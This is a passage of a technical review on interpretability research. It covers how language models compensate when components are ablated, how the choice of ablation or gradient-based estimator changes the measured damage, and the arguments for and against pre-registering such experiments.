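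Step-by-step refinement is at least possible in tabular models. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, a small model that applied one layer repeatedly performed about as well as a model with six different layers. But the looped model was designed to refine step by step, so this result can't show that ordinary language models do the same.

### Training that rewards robustness

Backups could also exist because training favours models that keep working when a part fails. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout was the cause, but McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a Chinchilla model trained without it. Dropout might still strengthen compensation, which one could check by training otherwise identical models with and without it. The conjecture that training occasionally breaks components also remains untested.

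Suppression is easier to explain because it could help even an undamaged model, for instance by curbing overconfidence. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it also corrects an overshoot. They measured the logit difference after each layer of six Pythia models. In the four smaller models, it rose above its final value and then fell, but in the two largest it peaked at the output.

Overshoot and suppression broadly developed together during training in the four models that Gupta and colleagues could check, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. The average overshoot also disappeared when they compared the answer with the mean of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

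### Unnatural activations

An ablation may produce a combination of activations that no text could produce. The model never encountered such a state in training, so it may behave erratically. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was intentional, but became more cautious when they found that normalisation, which has no such purpose, restores part of the lost logit. They suspect that other cases of self-repair are similar side effects, but don't claim that all are, since normalisation accounts for only part of the compensation.

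*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how an intervention can mislead by moving a model's activations along "dormant" directions, in which they never vary across the model's inputs. This can change the model's behaviour through a pathway that no real input uses. Researchers disagree about how common such pathways are, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

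A component that is inactive in the normal run and active after an ablation could therefore be a backup or an artefact. Checking whether it ever does the same job on ordinary text, as the backup name movers do, helps distinguish the two. A general disturbance is also a poor explanation for the backup name movers, because Gong and colleagues failed to expose them with equally damaging ablations of other heads.

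### A dose instead of a deletion

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation comes from fixed couplings that are active before any ablation. They measured these couplings by changing an earlier signal in steps instead of deleting it.

Their experiment on true-or-false judgements used four instruction-tuned models and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. The score was the average logit of the tokens for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the paired statement removed 53–57% of the score.

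They describe every change to the core as a dose, λ. If a is the core's normal activation and m is the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner statement, then the activation at dose λ is

a(λ) = m + λ(a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the core's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 makes it the same for both statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it has on the partner statement.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. A dose of 0.5 sets it to 5. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" that is twice as strong. Every ablation of the core is a dose in this sense, although the experimenter usually doesn't know which dose.

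At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution E of a later unit, such as a neuron. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement at the same dose, and recorded how far the score fell. A positive E means that the unit supports the right verdict. They propose that

E = own + γλ

where "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core's signal and γ is the strength of the coupling. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, which contributes less.

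One counterweight neuron in the Mistral model has an own term of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. The line gives a contribution of −0.79 in the normal run, −0.39 at a dose of 0, and about zero at a dose of −1. At doses below −1, the neuron supported the right verdict. A fixed coupling is enough to produce this change of sign, even though it would look like a reaction to damage.

A counterweight does not have to oppose the answer in the normal run, because the definition depends only on the slope. Another unit in the same model, part of an attention head's output, has an own term of 0.30 and a γ of −0.08. By its fitted line, it contributes 0.22 in the normal run and 0.30 once the core's signal is gone, which makes it a backup component as defined earlier. A fixed coupling can therefore produce backups as well as released suppression.

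### How well the line fits

Before changing any doses, Ahmad and colleagues used the models' weights to choose later units that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". Of the 81 units, the 68 reported earlier as responding to the core had slopes that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

This criterion establishes that a unit responds to the dose, but not that it responds linearly. With separate own terms for true and false statements, a linear fit explained 82–91% of the variance for the median unit in each model. With a single own term, it explained less than 20% for several of the 68 units.

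They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% (in the Mistral model) and 91% (in the Llama model) of the variance in the new measurements. Because the new doses lie between the old ones, any smooth curve would have predicted these measurements fairly well. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments cut the weighted squared error to about a quarter of that of the fitted lines, and a quadratic curve did even better. The researchers therefore conclude that the response is smooth and approximately linear. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off.

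The test also averaged over hundreds of statement pairs, which could hide switches. Suppose a unit turns on abruptly for every pair, but at a different dose for each. If these thresholds are spread evenly between 1 and −1, the average response is a straight line.

The size of a coupling can be partly estimated from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector the core writes matches the weights a later unit uses to read the stream. This match had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of γ in the four models. A forecaster could therefore list the units most likely to respond, without running the model. But the match doesn't give the sign of γ or its exact size, and it misses couplings that work through attention patterns. It also correlates about as strongly with a unit's contribution in the normal run, so it may not isolate the coupling.

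The same units responded in the base versions of the models, so the couplings do not come from instruction tuning. The evidence is otherwise narrow, because it comes mainly from one true-or-false task with a one-word answer, and from units the researchers selected because their effects on the vocabulary were easy to interpret.

### The same test on the IOI heads

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small with prompts in which the two names trade places. The core was two of the three name movers. Of ten later heads in the known circuit, seven had a reliable slope and an approximately straight response, and all seven were counterweights. All ten had reliable slopes when contributions were measured as in the true-or-false experiment, so the number of heads with reliable slopes depends partly on the method.

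Ahmad and colleagues label five of the seven heads as backup name movers. Four of these, all but head 6 in layer 11, are among the eight that Wang and colleagues named. Of the other four in that original list, heads 1 and 6 in layer 10 showed no measurable response, and the remaining two are in the same layer as the core, so the core can't affect them.

The other two heads that passed are the third name mover and the copy-suppression head in layer 10. The copy-suppression head has by far the strongest coupling (γ = −0.89, compared with −0.02 to −0.13 for the five heads labelled as backups). The IOI results therefore support the account most strongly for a head that researchers already knew to oppose the answer.

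The flat response of head 6 in layer 10 is puzzling because the head's direct effect tripled when Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers. The two experiments differ in several ways, including how the head's contribution was measured, but the unfinished-task account may also explain the discrepancy. Trading the names changes which name the name movers copy, but they still copy one, so a head that responds to whether the copying is done would have no change to respond to at any dose.

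The dose scale varies only what differs between two paired prompts, so it can't detect a response to the loss of a signal they share. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that their results don't rule out components that have no coupling in the normal run and turn on only after an ablation.

### Three sources of repair across model sizes

Gupta and colleagues split repair by source, and their results suggest that weaker suppression does not explain all of it. If it did, the suppressing heads would have to supply nearly all the repair apart from normalisation. In the ten-head ablation of GPT-2 XL described earlier, they supplied only about a third of the repair, while other heads and MLP layers supplied about half. With 20 or more heads ablated, the other components supplied at least twice as much as the suppressing heads.

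Backups may not have supplied everything credited to the other components. That share includes any weakening of MLP neurons that opposed the answer, and it could also include counterweights that already supported the answer.

The comparison across Pythia models shows that the balance changes with size. Gupta and colleagues adjusted the ablations so that each model lost about 0.8 logits of direct effect, then tested them on 2,000 new IOI prompts. The figures are in logits, rounded to two decimals:

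| Pythia model | Direct effect lost | Released suppression | Other components | Normalisation | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models recovered slightly more than they had lost, but the two largest recovered only about a third of their loss. Released suppression accounted for most of the repair at 410M but almost none at 1B and 1.4B. A forecast based only on the smallest model would have predicted the wrong mechanism in the next two and far too much repair in the two largest.

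A channel can also look inactive because another one acted first. In the 1B model, a single backup head supplied most of the attention heads' positive response. When the researchers held that head at its normal output, the damage rose only from −0.23 to −0.13. When they also held the suppressing heads fixed, the damage rose to 0.82, which is about the size of the direct effect that was lost. The suppressing heads probably didn't reduce their suppression at first because the backup head had already restored the signal they respond to.

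The 12B model still has backup heads, even though its attention heads supplied a net repair of only 0.07 logits. Holding 34 responding heads at their normal outputs raised the damage by 0.30 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in other heads may partly cancel the backups' contributions.

They also removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads, leaving it in place for the rest of the model. The suppressing heads still suppressed less. The backup heads did not contribute more, although they had after a full ablation. So the suppressing heads respond directly to the retrieval heads, while the backup heads seem to respond to some wider change in the model.

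This result counts against the simplest form of both the fixed-coupling and the unfinished-task accounts. If a backup read the retrieval heads' output directly, either as a signal to counteract or as a sign that the task was done, removing that output from its input should have been enough to make it respond. Either account could still hold if other components pass the change on to the backup.

Repair also declines with model size when heads are rounded to lower precision rather than deleted. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, the damage rose from 55% of the lost direct effect at 410M parameters to 91% at 12B. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% in the smallest model tested to 98% in the largest. But there was only one trained model of each size. Also, exactly two suppressing heads were counted in every model in the Pythia ablations, so some of the apparent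 decline in released suppression could come from suppressors missed in the larger models.

### What each account predicts

The accounts are compatible, since different components may compensate for different reasons. They nevertheless lead to different expectations for a new ablation:

| Account | Expected result | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished task | Later heads that can do the same job take over. Heads with no later equivalent get little repair. | A backup that never does this job on ordinary text |
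| Robustness from training | Models compensate more if parts failed more often during training. | No difference between matched models trained with and without dropout (against the dropout version) |
| Unnatural activations | The share of the direct effect restored shrinks as the replacement gets closer to normal activations. | The same share restored when activations stay within their normal range |
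| Fixed coupling | Each later component responds in proportion to the change in the signal it reads. | A component that ignores small changes but responds to complete removal |

The robustness account is the least useful for predicting the effect of a particular ablation, because it explains why backups might exist but not which components they are.

An experimenter could distinguish a fixed coupling from a switch by scaling the ablated component's whole output down to zero in small steps. If the coupling is fixed and linear, and a 10% reduction makes a later head contribute 0.03 more to the answer, complete removal should make that head contribute about 0.3 more. With a switch, the head's contribution would stay flat until the signal fell below some threshold and then jump.

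A second test is to increase the output by 10%. A fixed coupling should then reduce the later head's contribution by 0.03, while a switch that is off would stay off. The self-repressing heads respond as a fixed coupling would, and the roughly even growth of the backup name movers' outputs in the experiment by Gong and colleagues also suggests a coupling. But that growth, like the lines of Ahmad and colleagues, is an average over prompts, so the experimenter would have to plot the response for each prompt separately.

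Scaling the whole output also changes signals that paired prompts share, whereas swapping the names leaves those signals in place. The final normalisation should stay at its original scale, so that rescaling is not mistaken for a response by the later head. A jump in the response that occurs only when activations leave their normal range would be weak evidence for a backup, because it could be an artefact. If small changes predict the response to full ablation, a forecaster can estimate much of the compensation without running that ablation.

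## How the choice of ablation or estimator changes the measured damage

The damage measured by full ablation depends on what replaces the component's output, so a forecaster has no single figure to predict. A coding error or a poor choice of score can also distort the measurement. Researchers sometimes estimate damage with methods that need less compute, and these capture different parts of the compensation.

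### What replaces the missing output

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several replacements, each of which suits a different question:

- Zero ablation uses zeros. It measures what the model loses if the component writes nothing, including anything it normally writes on every prompt.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. It measures the value of the component's variation between those prompts.
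- Resample ablation uses the component's output on a randomly chosen prompt. It measures the cost of giving the model information about the wrong input.
- Counterfactual ablation uses the output on a matched prompt, such as an IOI sentence with unrelated names. It measures the value of the information that differs between the two prompts.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson propose, uses a constant trained to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. It measures how well the model could do without the component's information about the prompt.

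The effect of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are used to compute the mean. If a head signals on every IOI prompt that a name should come next, replacing its output with its mean over IOI prompts preserves that signal, while zero ablation removes it.

The value that replaces a component's output can change both the size and the direction of the measured effect. A 2026 experiment on one layer of Gemma-2-2B measured a feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing an attention head's output cut the feature's activation by 57%, while replacing the output with its average raised the activation by 7%. Someone who had tried only zeros would have concluded that this head drives the feature.

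### Deleted and misleading information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. It deletes information about the prompt, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing.

Li and Janson give the example of a classifier that relies on a single component to choose between two labels. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%. Replacing the component's output with its output on an input with the other label instead makes the classifier certain of the wrong label. They measure damage by the KL divergence between the original and ablated models' probabilities. The damage is about 0.69 in the first case and infinite in the second, although both ablations remove the same information.

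Among replacements that don't depend on the prompt, the optimal constant does the least average damage. A random replacement's average damage is an average over the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

They ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task:

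| Replacement | Average damage (KL divergence) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.0584 | 0.59 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.83 |
| Output on a random prompt | 0.0559 | 0.83 |
| Output on a matched prompt | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.91 |

For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. It did 89% as much as counterfactual ablation, so a minority of components must account for the large gap in average damage between those two methods.

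These figures can't be converted into logits. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary and is never negative, so it can't show that an ablation raised the right answer's logit. Optimal ablation may also understate a component's role. Li and Janson acknowledge that the trained constant could activate mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use, but they doubt that models have many such mechanisms, because redundancy wastes capacity. The backup name movers make this possibility more plausible, at least on the IOI task.

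### Ablating the wrong numbers

An experimenter may also ablate something other than the intended head. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads computes 64 numbers. The layer joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix to get its output, which also has 768 entries. Removing a head means setting its 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. Each entry of the output may contain contributions from all 12 heads, so setting 64 of those entries to zero may remove part of every head's contribution instead.

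In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that zeroed 64 entries of the layer's output, after multiplication by the output matrix had already combined the heads. Suppose a layer has a two-dimensional output, and head A writes (3, 3) while head B writes (1, −1), for a total of (4, 2). Removing head A should leave (1, −1). Zeroing the first entry instead leaves (0, 2), which removes half of each head's output.

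Huang compared the two procedures on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and should continue with the fourth. The effects of the 144 heads under the faulty procedure were almost uncorrelated with their effects under the correct one (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. The faulty code runs without an error and produces plausible results, so Huang's software includes a test that the ablation changes only the intended head's numbers.

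### Scores that can't register damage

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right and none of the arithmetic questions used for comparison. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it couldn't show damage from any ablation on the arithmetic task. On the copying task, an ablation could lower the right word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing accuracy. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which would fall by about 0.41 in this example.

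Log-probability also compresses damage when the model is very confident in the answer. Suppose the answer has only one serious rival, and an ablation cuts the answer's lead over it by 2 logits. The answer's log-probability falls by just 0.016 if the lead drops from 6 to 4, but by 1 if it drops from 1 to −1.

A drop in the score should also be compared with the drop from ablating other heads, because removing any head might do some harm. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts and tested them on another 100. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. Three of the five were in the first layer, so Huang also drew random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones, and the average drop for these was 0.051. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind did as much damage as the chosen heads.

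The five heads matter more than most on the copying task, but they may matter just as much on other tasks. Ablating them did more damage on copying than on arithmetic, by 0.139, and random sets of heads showed at least as large a gap 7.8% of the time. In a larger rerun, the gap shrank to 0.056, and random sets showed at least as large a gap 27.4% of the time. All of these ablations replaced activations with zeros, so part of the damage could come from activations that never occur in normal use.

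### Changing one route at a time

Full ablation changes what every later component reads. Path patching changes only one route. To find out how much a name mover depends on an S-inhibition head, for example, a researcher can do the following:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run it on an altered prompt and save the S-inhibition head's output.
3. Recompute the name mover on the original prompt with that one output swapped in and all its other inputs unchanged.
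4. Pass the name mover's new output on to the logits.

In the last step, the researcher can let later components respond or hold them fixed. Li and Janson let them respond, while Wang and colleagues held the other heads fixed. If the chosen route leads straight from a component to the output, path patching measures that component's direct effect. Changing all of a component's routes at once is the same as ablating the component with the same replacement.

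The effects of cutting single routes need not add up to the damage from full ablation. Suppose an early head supplies the name to both heads in the OR gate described above. Cutting either route alone does no damage, but cutting both does damage of 3. Path patching is therefore better for finding out how a component acts than for predicting the damage from removing it.

### Estimating damage from gradients

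Measuring damage exactly takes a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per position. Attribution patching estimates the damage for all of them from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients:

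estimated damage = (c − c′)·g

Here c is the component's normal output, c′ is the replacement, and g is the gradient, which measures how much the answer's logit responds to a small change in c. The direct effect formula uses u/σ instead of g. The gradient also includes every route through later components and the final normalisation, so attribution patching captures some compensation.

A gradient-based estimate captures compensation that grows in proportion to the change, like the fixed couplings in the previous section. For example, if a later component always cancels 70% of an earlier one's contribution, the gradient includes this and the estimate is exact. The estimate misses a backup that switches on only after most of the signal has gone, because a small change would not trigger it.

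Kramár and colleagues identify saturated attention as one of two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. Suppose a head attends to two positions and gives one a weight of 0.998 because its score is 6 higher than the other's. If the replacement makes that score 2 lower than the other, the weight falls to 0.12. But when the weight is near 0.998, it barely responds to small changes in the score, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02.

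AtP*, the improved version of attribution patching that Kramár and colleagues propose, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the steps that follow. This takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

### When direct and indirect effects cancel

The other reason is cancellation. Suppose removing a head takes away a direct effect of 2.0 and later components restore 1.7, so the damage is 0.3. If the gradient overstates the compensation by 15%, the estimated compensation is 1.955 and the estimated damage is 0.045. The error of 0.255 is 85% of the true damage. Attribution patching is therefore especially error-prone for components whose direct effect is large and mostly compensated for.

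AtP* responds with a procedure called GradDrop. It repeats the estimate once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. If all the compensation passes through one layer, blocking that layer reveals the full direct effect of 2.0. In a 12-layer model, the other relevant estimates stay at 0.045, and the average comes to about 0.22. (The calculation leaves out the layer that contains the head itself.)

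That happens to be close to the true damage of 0.3, but GradDrop does not estimate damage. If compensation were perfect and every other estimate were zero, the head would still score about 0.18. The absolute values also hide whether an ablation helps or hurts. GradDrop is meant to keep important components in the ranking so that a researcher can then measure them exactly.

In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues needed less compute to find the most important components with attribution patching than with the alternatives they tried, and AtP* improved on attribution patching further. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tended to differ between prompts. They compared only rankings, so their results don't show how accurately attribution patching or AtP* estimates the size of an effect.

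### How accurate the estimates are

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching estimates with exact results for the five components with the largest effects in each of fourteen combinations of model and task. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest measured effects. On the IOI task, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4.

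Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds. As a component's output moves away from its normal value, later components respond differently and the gradient changes. Zhang and Wang correct for this with a second-order term that estimates how fast the gradient changes from c to c′.

For GPT-2 on the IOI task, a single correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the change into five steps reduced it to 3%. For Pythia-410M on the same task, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. The method helped much less on factual statements completed by Llama-3.1-8B, where five steps lowered the error from 53% to 49%.

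An estimator that predicts measured effects well in one model may not do so in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.946 between estimated and measured effects in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5. Both models control robots by following written instructions. In a pre-registered project described later, the estimates ran opposite to the measured effects.

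Averaging over many prompts does not necessarily remove the error, because a component's error often has the same sign on most of them. To correct for this, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured some effects exactly on calibration prompts and added each component's average error to its estimates on new prompts. This reduced the error in the average effects by 75–79% in two models on factual statements, but increased it by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B on the IOI task. Zhang et al. suspect selection bias, since they had taken the exact measurements where the estimated effects were largest.

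### Removing an output or restoring it

Researchers sometimes reverse the experiment. They run the model on an altered prompt, insert one component's output from the original prompt, and measure how much of the original answer returns. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show why this gain can differ from the damage in a counterfactual ablation:

damage from removing = gain from restoring + interaction

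The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the original or the altered prompt.

Restoring the output of head 9 in layer 9, one of the three name movers in GPT-2 small, added 2.575 logits. Removing it subtracted only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. In the original run, the rest of the model could make up for most of the loss. Duplicate-token heads showed the reverse pattern. Removing one did damage, but restoring one added almost nothing because the heads that use its output were still processing a prompt without a repeated name.

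The gap depends on how much the two prompts differ. The rankings of heads by removal and by restoration had a correlation of 0.51 when the altered IOI prompts had unrelated names, and 0.92 when they only swapped the two names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the logit responds linearly to changes between the two runs. Attribution patching would also be exact in that case.

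Interactions between components can make a larger ablation less harmful. On 1,000 prompts, replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The heads outside the circuit pushed the output towards the right name while the circuit was intact, but towards the wrong one after the circuit's outputs were replaced.

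The same experiments measured the damage from removing backup heads before and after the name movers were ablated. It hardly changed for three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, but rose from 0.05 to 0.31 for another backup, head 2 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues had found that the average damage from removing a backup more than doubled, but they used zero ablation and a single sentence template. Whether a head behaves like a backup may therefore depend partly on what replaces the ablated outputs.

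### What each method can forecast

The methods differ mainly in which responses from the rest of the model they include:

| Method | What it holds fixed | Compensation it includes | Value for forecasting full ablation damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | All other components and the final scale | None | Gives the loss before compensation |
| Path patching | All routes except the chosen one | Responses further along that route, unless the researcher freezes them | Identifies important routes, but their effects may not add up to the damage |
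| Attribution patching | The gradient from the normal run | Responses proportional to small changes | Can be accurate if the model responds almost linearly, but unreliable when large effects cancel |
| AtP* | The gradient after the attention weights, with one layer blocked at a time | A mixture of estimates with and without each layer's response | Helps to find components worth measuring, but does not give the size or sign of the damage |
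| Second-order correction | The gradient and its rate of change at one or more points | Smooth responses that are not proportional to the change | Usually closer to the measured size, but can overshoot when the change is large |
| Restoring an output | The altered prompt for the rest of the model | Responses that occur on the altered prompt | Can be far from the damage, as with 2.575 and 0.294 for the name mover |
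| Ablation with another replacement | Nothing after the component | All responses to that replacement | Often gives a similar ranking, but the size can differ several times over |

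## What pre-registration is, and the case for and against it in interpretability

A researcher who has seen the result of an ablation can nearly always explain it. They can say that the damage was small because other components compensated, or large because later components depended on the missing output. Either explanation may be true, but neither shows that the researcher could have predicted the damage. Pre-registration is a way to show that. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) defines it as committing to the steps of an analysis without knowing the outcome. Researchers usually do this by posting the plan to an independent registry, which dates and preserves it.

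A registration can contain a prediction, a plan for analysing the data, or both, and a forecast of ablation damage needs both. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, a reply to Nosek and colleagues, points out that the two have different purposes. Registering a plan to zero a head on 1,000 IOI prompts and report the average damage would prevent researchers from choosing between several measurements afterwards, but without a prediction of how much damage to expect, it wouldn't test any account of what the head does. If someone instead predicted "substantial damage" without specifying the measurement, almost any result could count as a success.

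### Hypotheses, test sets and replications

Many papers state a hypothesis in their introduction, but readers can't tell whether the researchers wrote it before or after the experiment. Presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as if it came before them is called HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"). *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns that HARKing leads to overconfidence whether or not it is deliberate. Researchers often do it unintentionally, because results look more predictable once we know them. Nosek and colleagues note that researchers may sincerely believe they predicted what they found.

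A held-out test set is data that a researcher keeps aside while developing a method. It limits what the researcher sees during development, but after opening it they can still pick the most flattering score or go back to the set repeatedly. Nosek and colleagues recommend combining a held-out set with registration. The researcher explores one part of the data, registers the resulting predictions, and only then opens the other part.

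Replication means repeating a study, usually with new data. It can show whether a result recurs, but not how many other analyses the original researcher tried and dropped.

### From drug trials to machine learning

Medical researchers adopted pre-registration first. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and *The long horizon of animal study preregistration* puts the turning point at when the editors of a top medical journal made registration a condition of publication. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit. Nosek and colleagues describe the later fall in positive results as dramatic, but they class it as correlational evidence because other things could also have changed between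 the two periods. They also say there is not yet enough experimental evidence that registration makes results more reproducible.

Psychologists took up pre-registration after many of their published findings failed to replicate. In the best-known replication project, 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did (described in Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*).

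Machine-learning researchers have tried pre-registration on a small scale. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues organised a NeurIPS workshop, *The pre-registration experiment* (2020), where reviewers judged papers before any results existed. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 papers on subjects from video generation to hand-pose estimation. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), machine-learning researchers tried out a registration template on an example task. Several might have misjudged their model's accuracy on new data if they had not followed the template. But as of October 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), publication venues for AI research did not require registration.

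### How choices made after seeing the data inflate success

Exploratory research looks for patterns that suggest hypotheses, and confirmatory research tests those hypotheses on data that didn't suggest them. Using the same data for both is circular, because a hypothesis chosen to fit a dataset will fit that dataset.

Suppose a researcher predicts that the damage from removing a head will be at least half the head's direct effect. The researcher can measure the damage in 12 ways, using any of three replacements for the head's output, two scores and two sets of prompts. The prediction is wrong, but each measurement has a 10% chance of seeming to confirm it. If the measurements were independent, the chance that at least one would seem to confirm the prediction would be 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%. Measurements on the same model are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 10%.

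The researcher need not run all 12 or intend to mislead anyone. After a disappointing result with zero ablation, they might recall that zeros produce unnatural activations and switch to mean ablation. That is a good reason to switch, but they might never have thought of it if they had liked the first result. The statisticians Gelman and Loken call this the garden of forking paths, and Nosek and colleagues stress that counting the analyses a researcher ran does not correct for it.

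Some critics deny that the order of prediction and result matters so much. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that if "confirmatory" just means "registered", the claim that registration adds credibility by separating confirmatory from exploratory work is a tautology. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference doesn't require registration. The critics have a point when readers can check the reasoning. The formula for how normalisation restores a lost logit follows from algebra, and it would be equally sound if Rushing and Nanda had derived it after their experiments. The order matters more when a researcher could have adjusted a prediction or a measurement to fit the result and readers can't check.

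A more practical objection is that young fields need exploration. Much of what researchers know about compensation, including the backup name movers and the role of normalisation, began as a surprise. Nosek and colleagues and Vaccaro reply that researchers can still explore under registration, as long as they label the results as exploratory. Labelling removes the logical conflict between registration and exploration, but not registration's effect on incentives. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises the possibility that registration could become a badge of honour and that supervisors could steer their students towards confirmatory work.

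Pre-registration can also help exploration. In *Why I like preregistration* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman compares it to an architect's scale model and says it helps him be "surprised in useful ways", though he mainly means simulating the data before collecting any. A researcher who has written down an expected damage of 0.5 will notice that a measured damage of 0.2 needs explaining.

However, pre-registration takes time. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) sums up the views of 355 researchers as "better science but more work". Of these, 299 had already used registration, so the survey is less informative about researchers who avoid it.

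### Many defensible ways to find a circuit

The argument for pre-registration in interpretability has three premises: researchers can choose between many defensible methods, the choice changes the conclusion, and readers can't see which methods a researcher tried. The different replacements, scores and prompt sets used to measure ablation damage support the first two premises, but the largest test of them concerns how researchers find circuits.

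Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts using the same software on the same model would reach the same conclusion. The question has legal weight because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale used GPT-2 small and the IOI task. The software scores the 32,491 connections between the model's components and keeps the most important ones as the circuit. An analyst has to choose:

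- one of seven methods for scoring connections
- one of 22 forms of ablation (five types that can each use four kinds of altered prompt, and two that use none)
- one of two prompt variants and one of five random samples of prompts
- one of four measures of how well a circuit performs, and one of three thresholds for its size

Multiplying these gives 18,480 combinations, or specifications. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale registered all the specifications before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

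A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model it mainly lies and how many components it involves, such as "late layers, sparse". Two specifications "flip" if they lead to different statements. The flip rate is the probability that a randomly chosen pair flips:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of specifications, n is the number that lead to a particular statement, and the sum is over all statements. If six of ten specifications lead to one statement and four to another, the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90 ≈ 53%.

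The measured flip rate was 73.2%, far above the 20% that Mahale had registered as the threshold for instability. The specifications produced nine different statements, so the rate could not have been much above 89%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of specifications, was that the circuit is in early layers. The next, from 28.5%, was that it is in late layers.

More than half of the registered specifications never produced a statement. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these (52.3%), no circuit met the registered size threshold, so the flip rate describes only the remaining 7,561. Each performance measure had 3,960 specifications, of which the threshold eliminated 13 for one measure and 3,083 for another. The first measure therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%. A different mix might have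 given a different flip rate.

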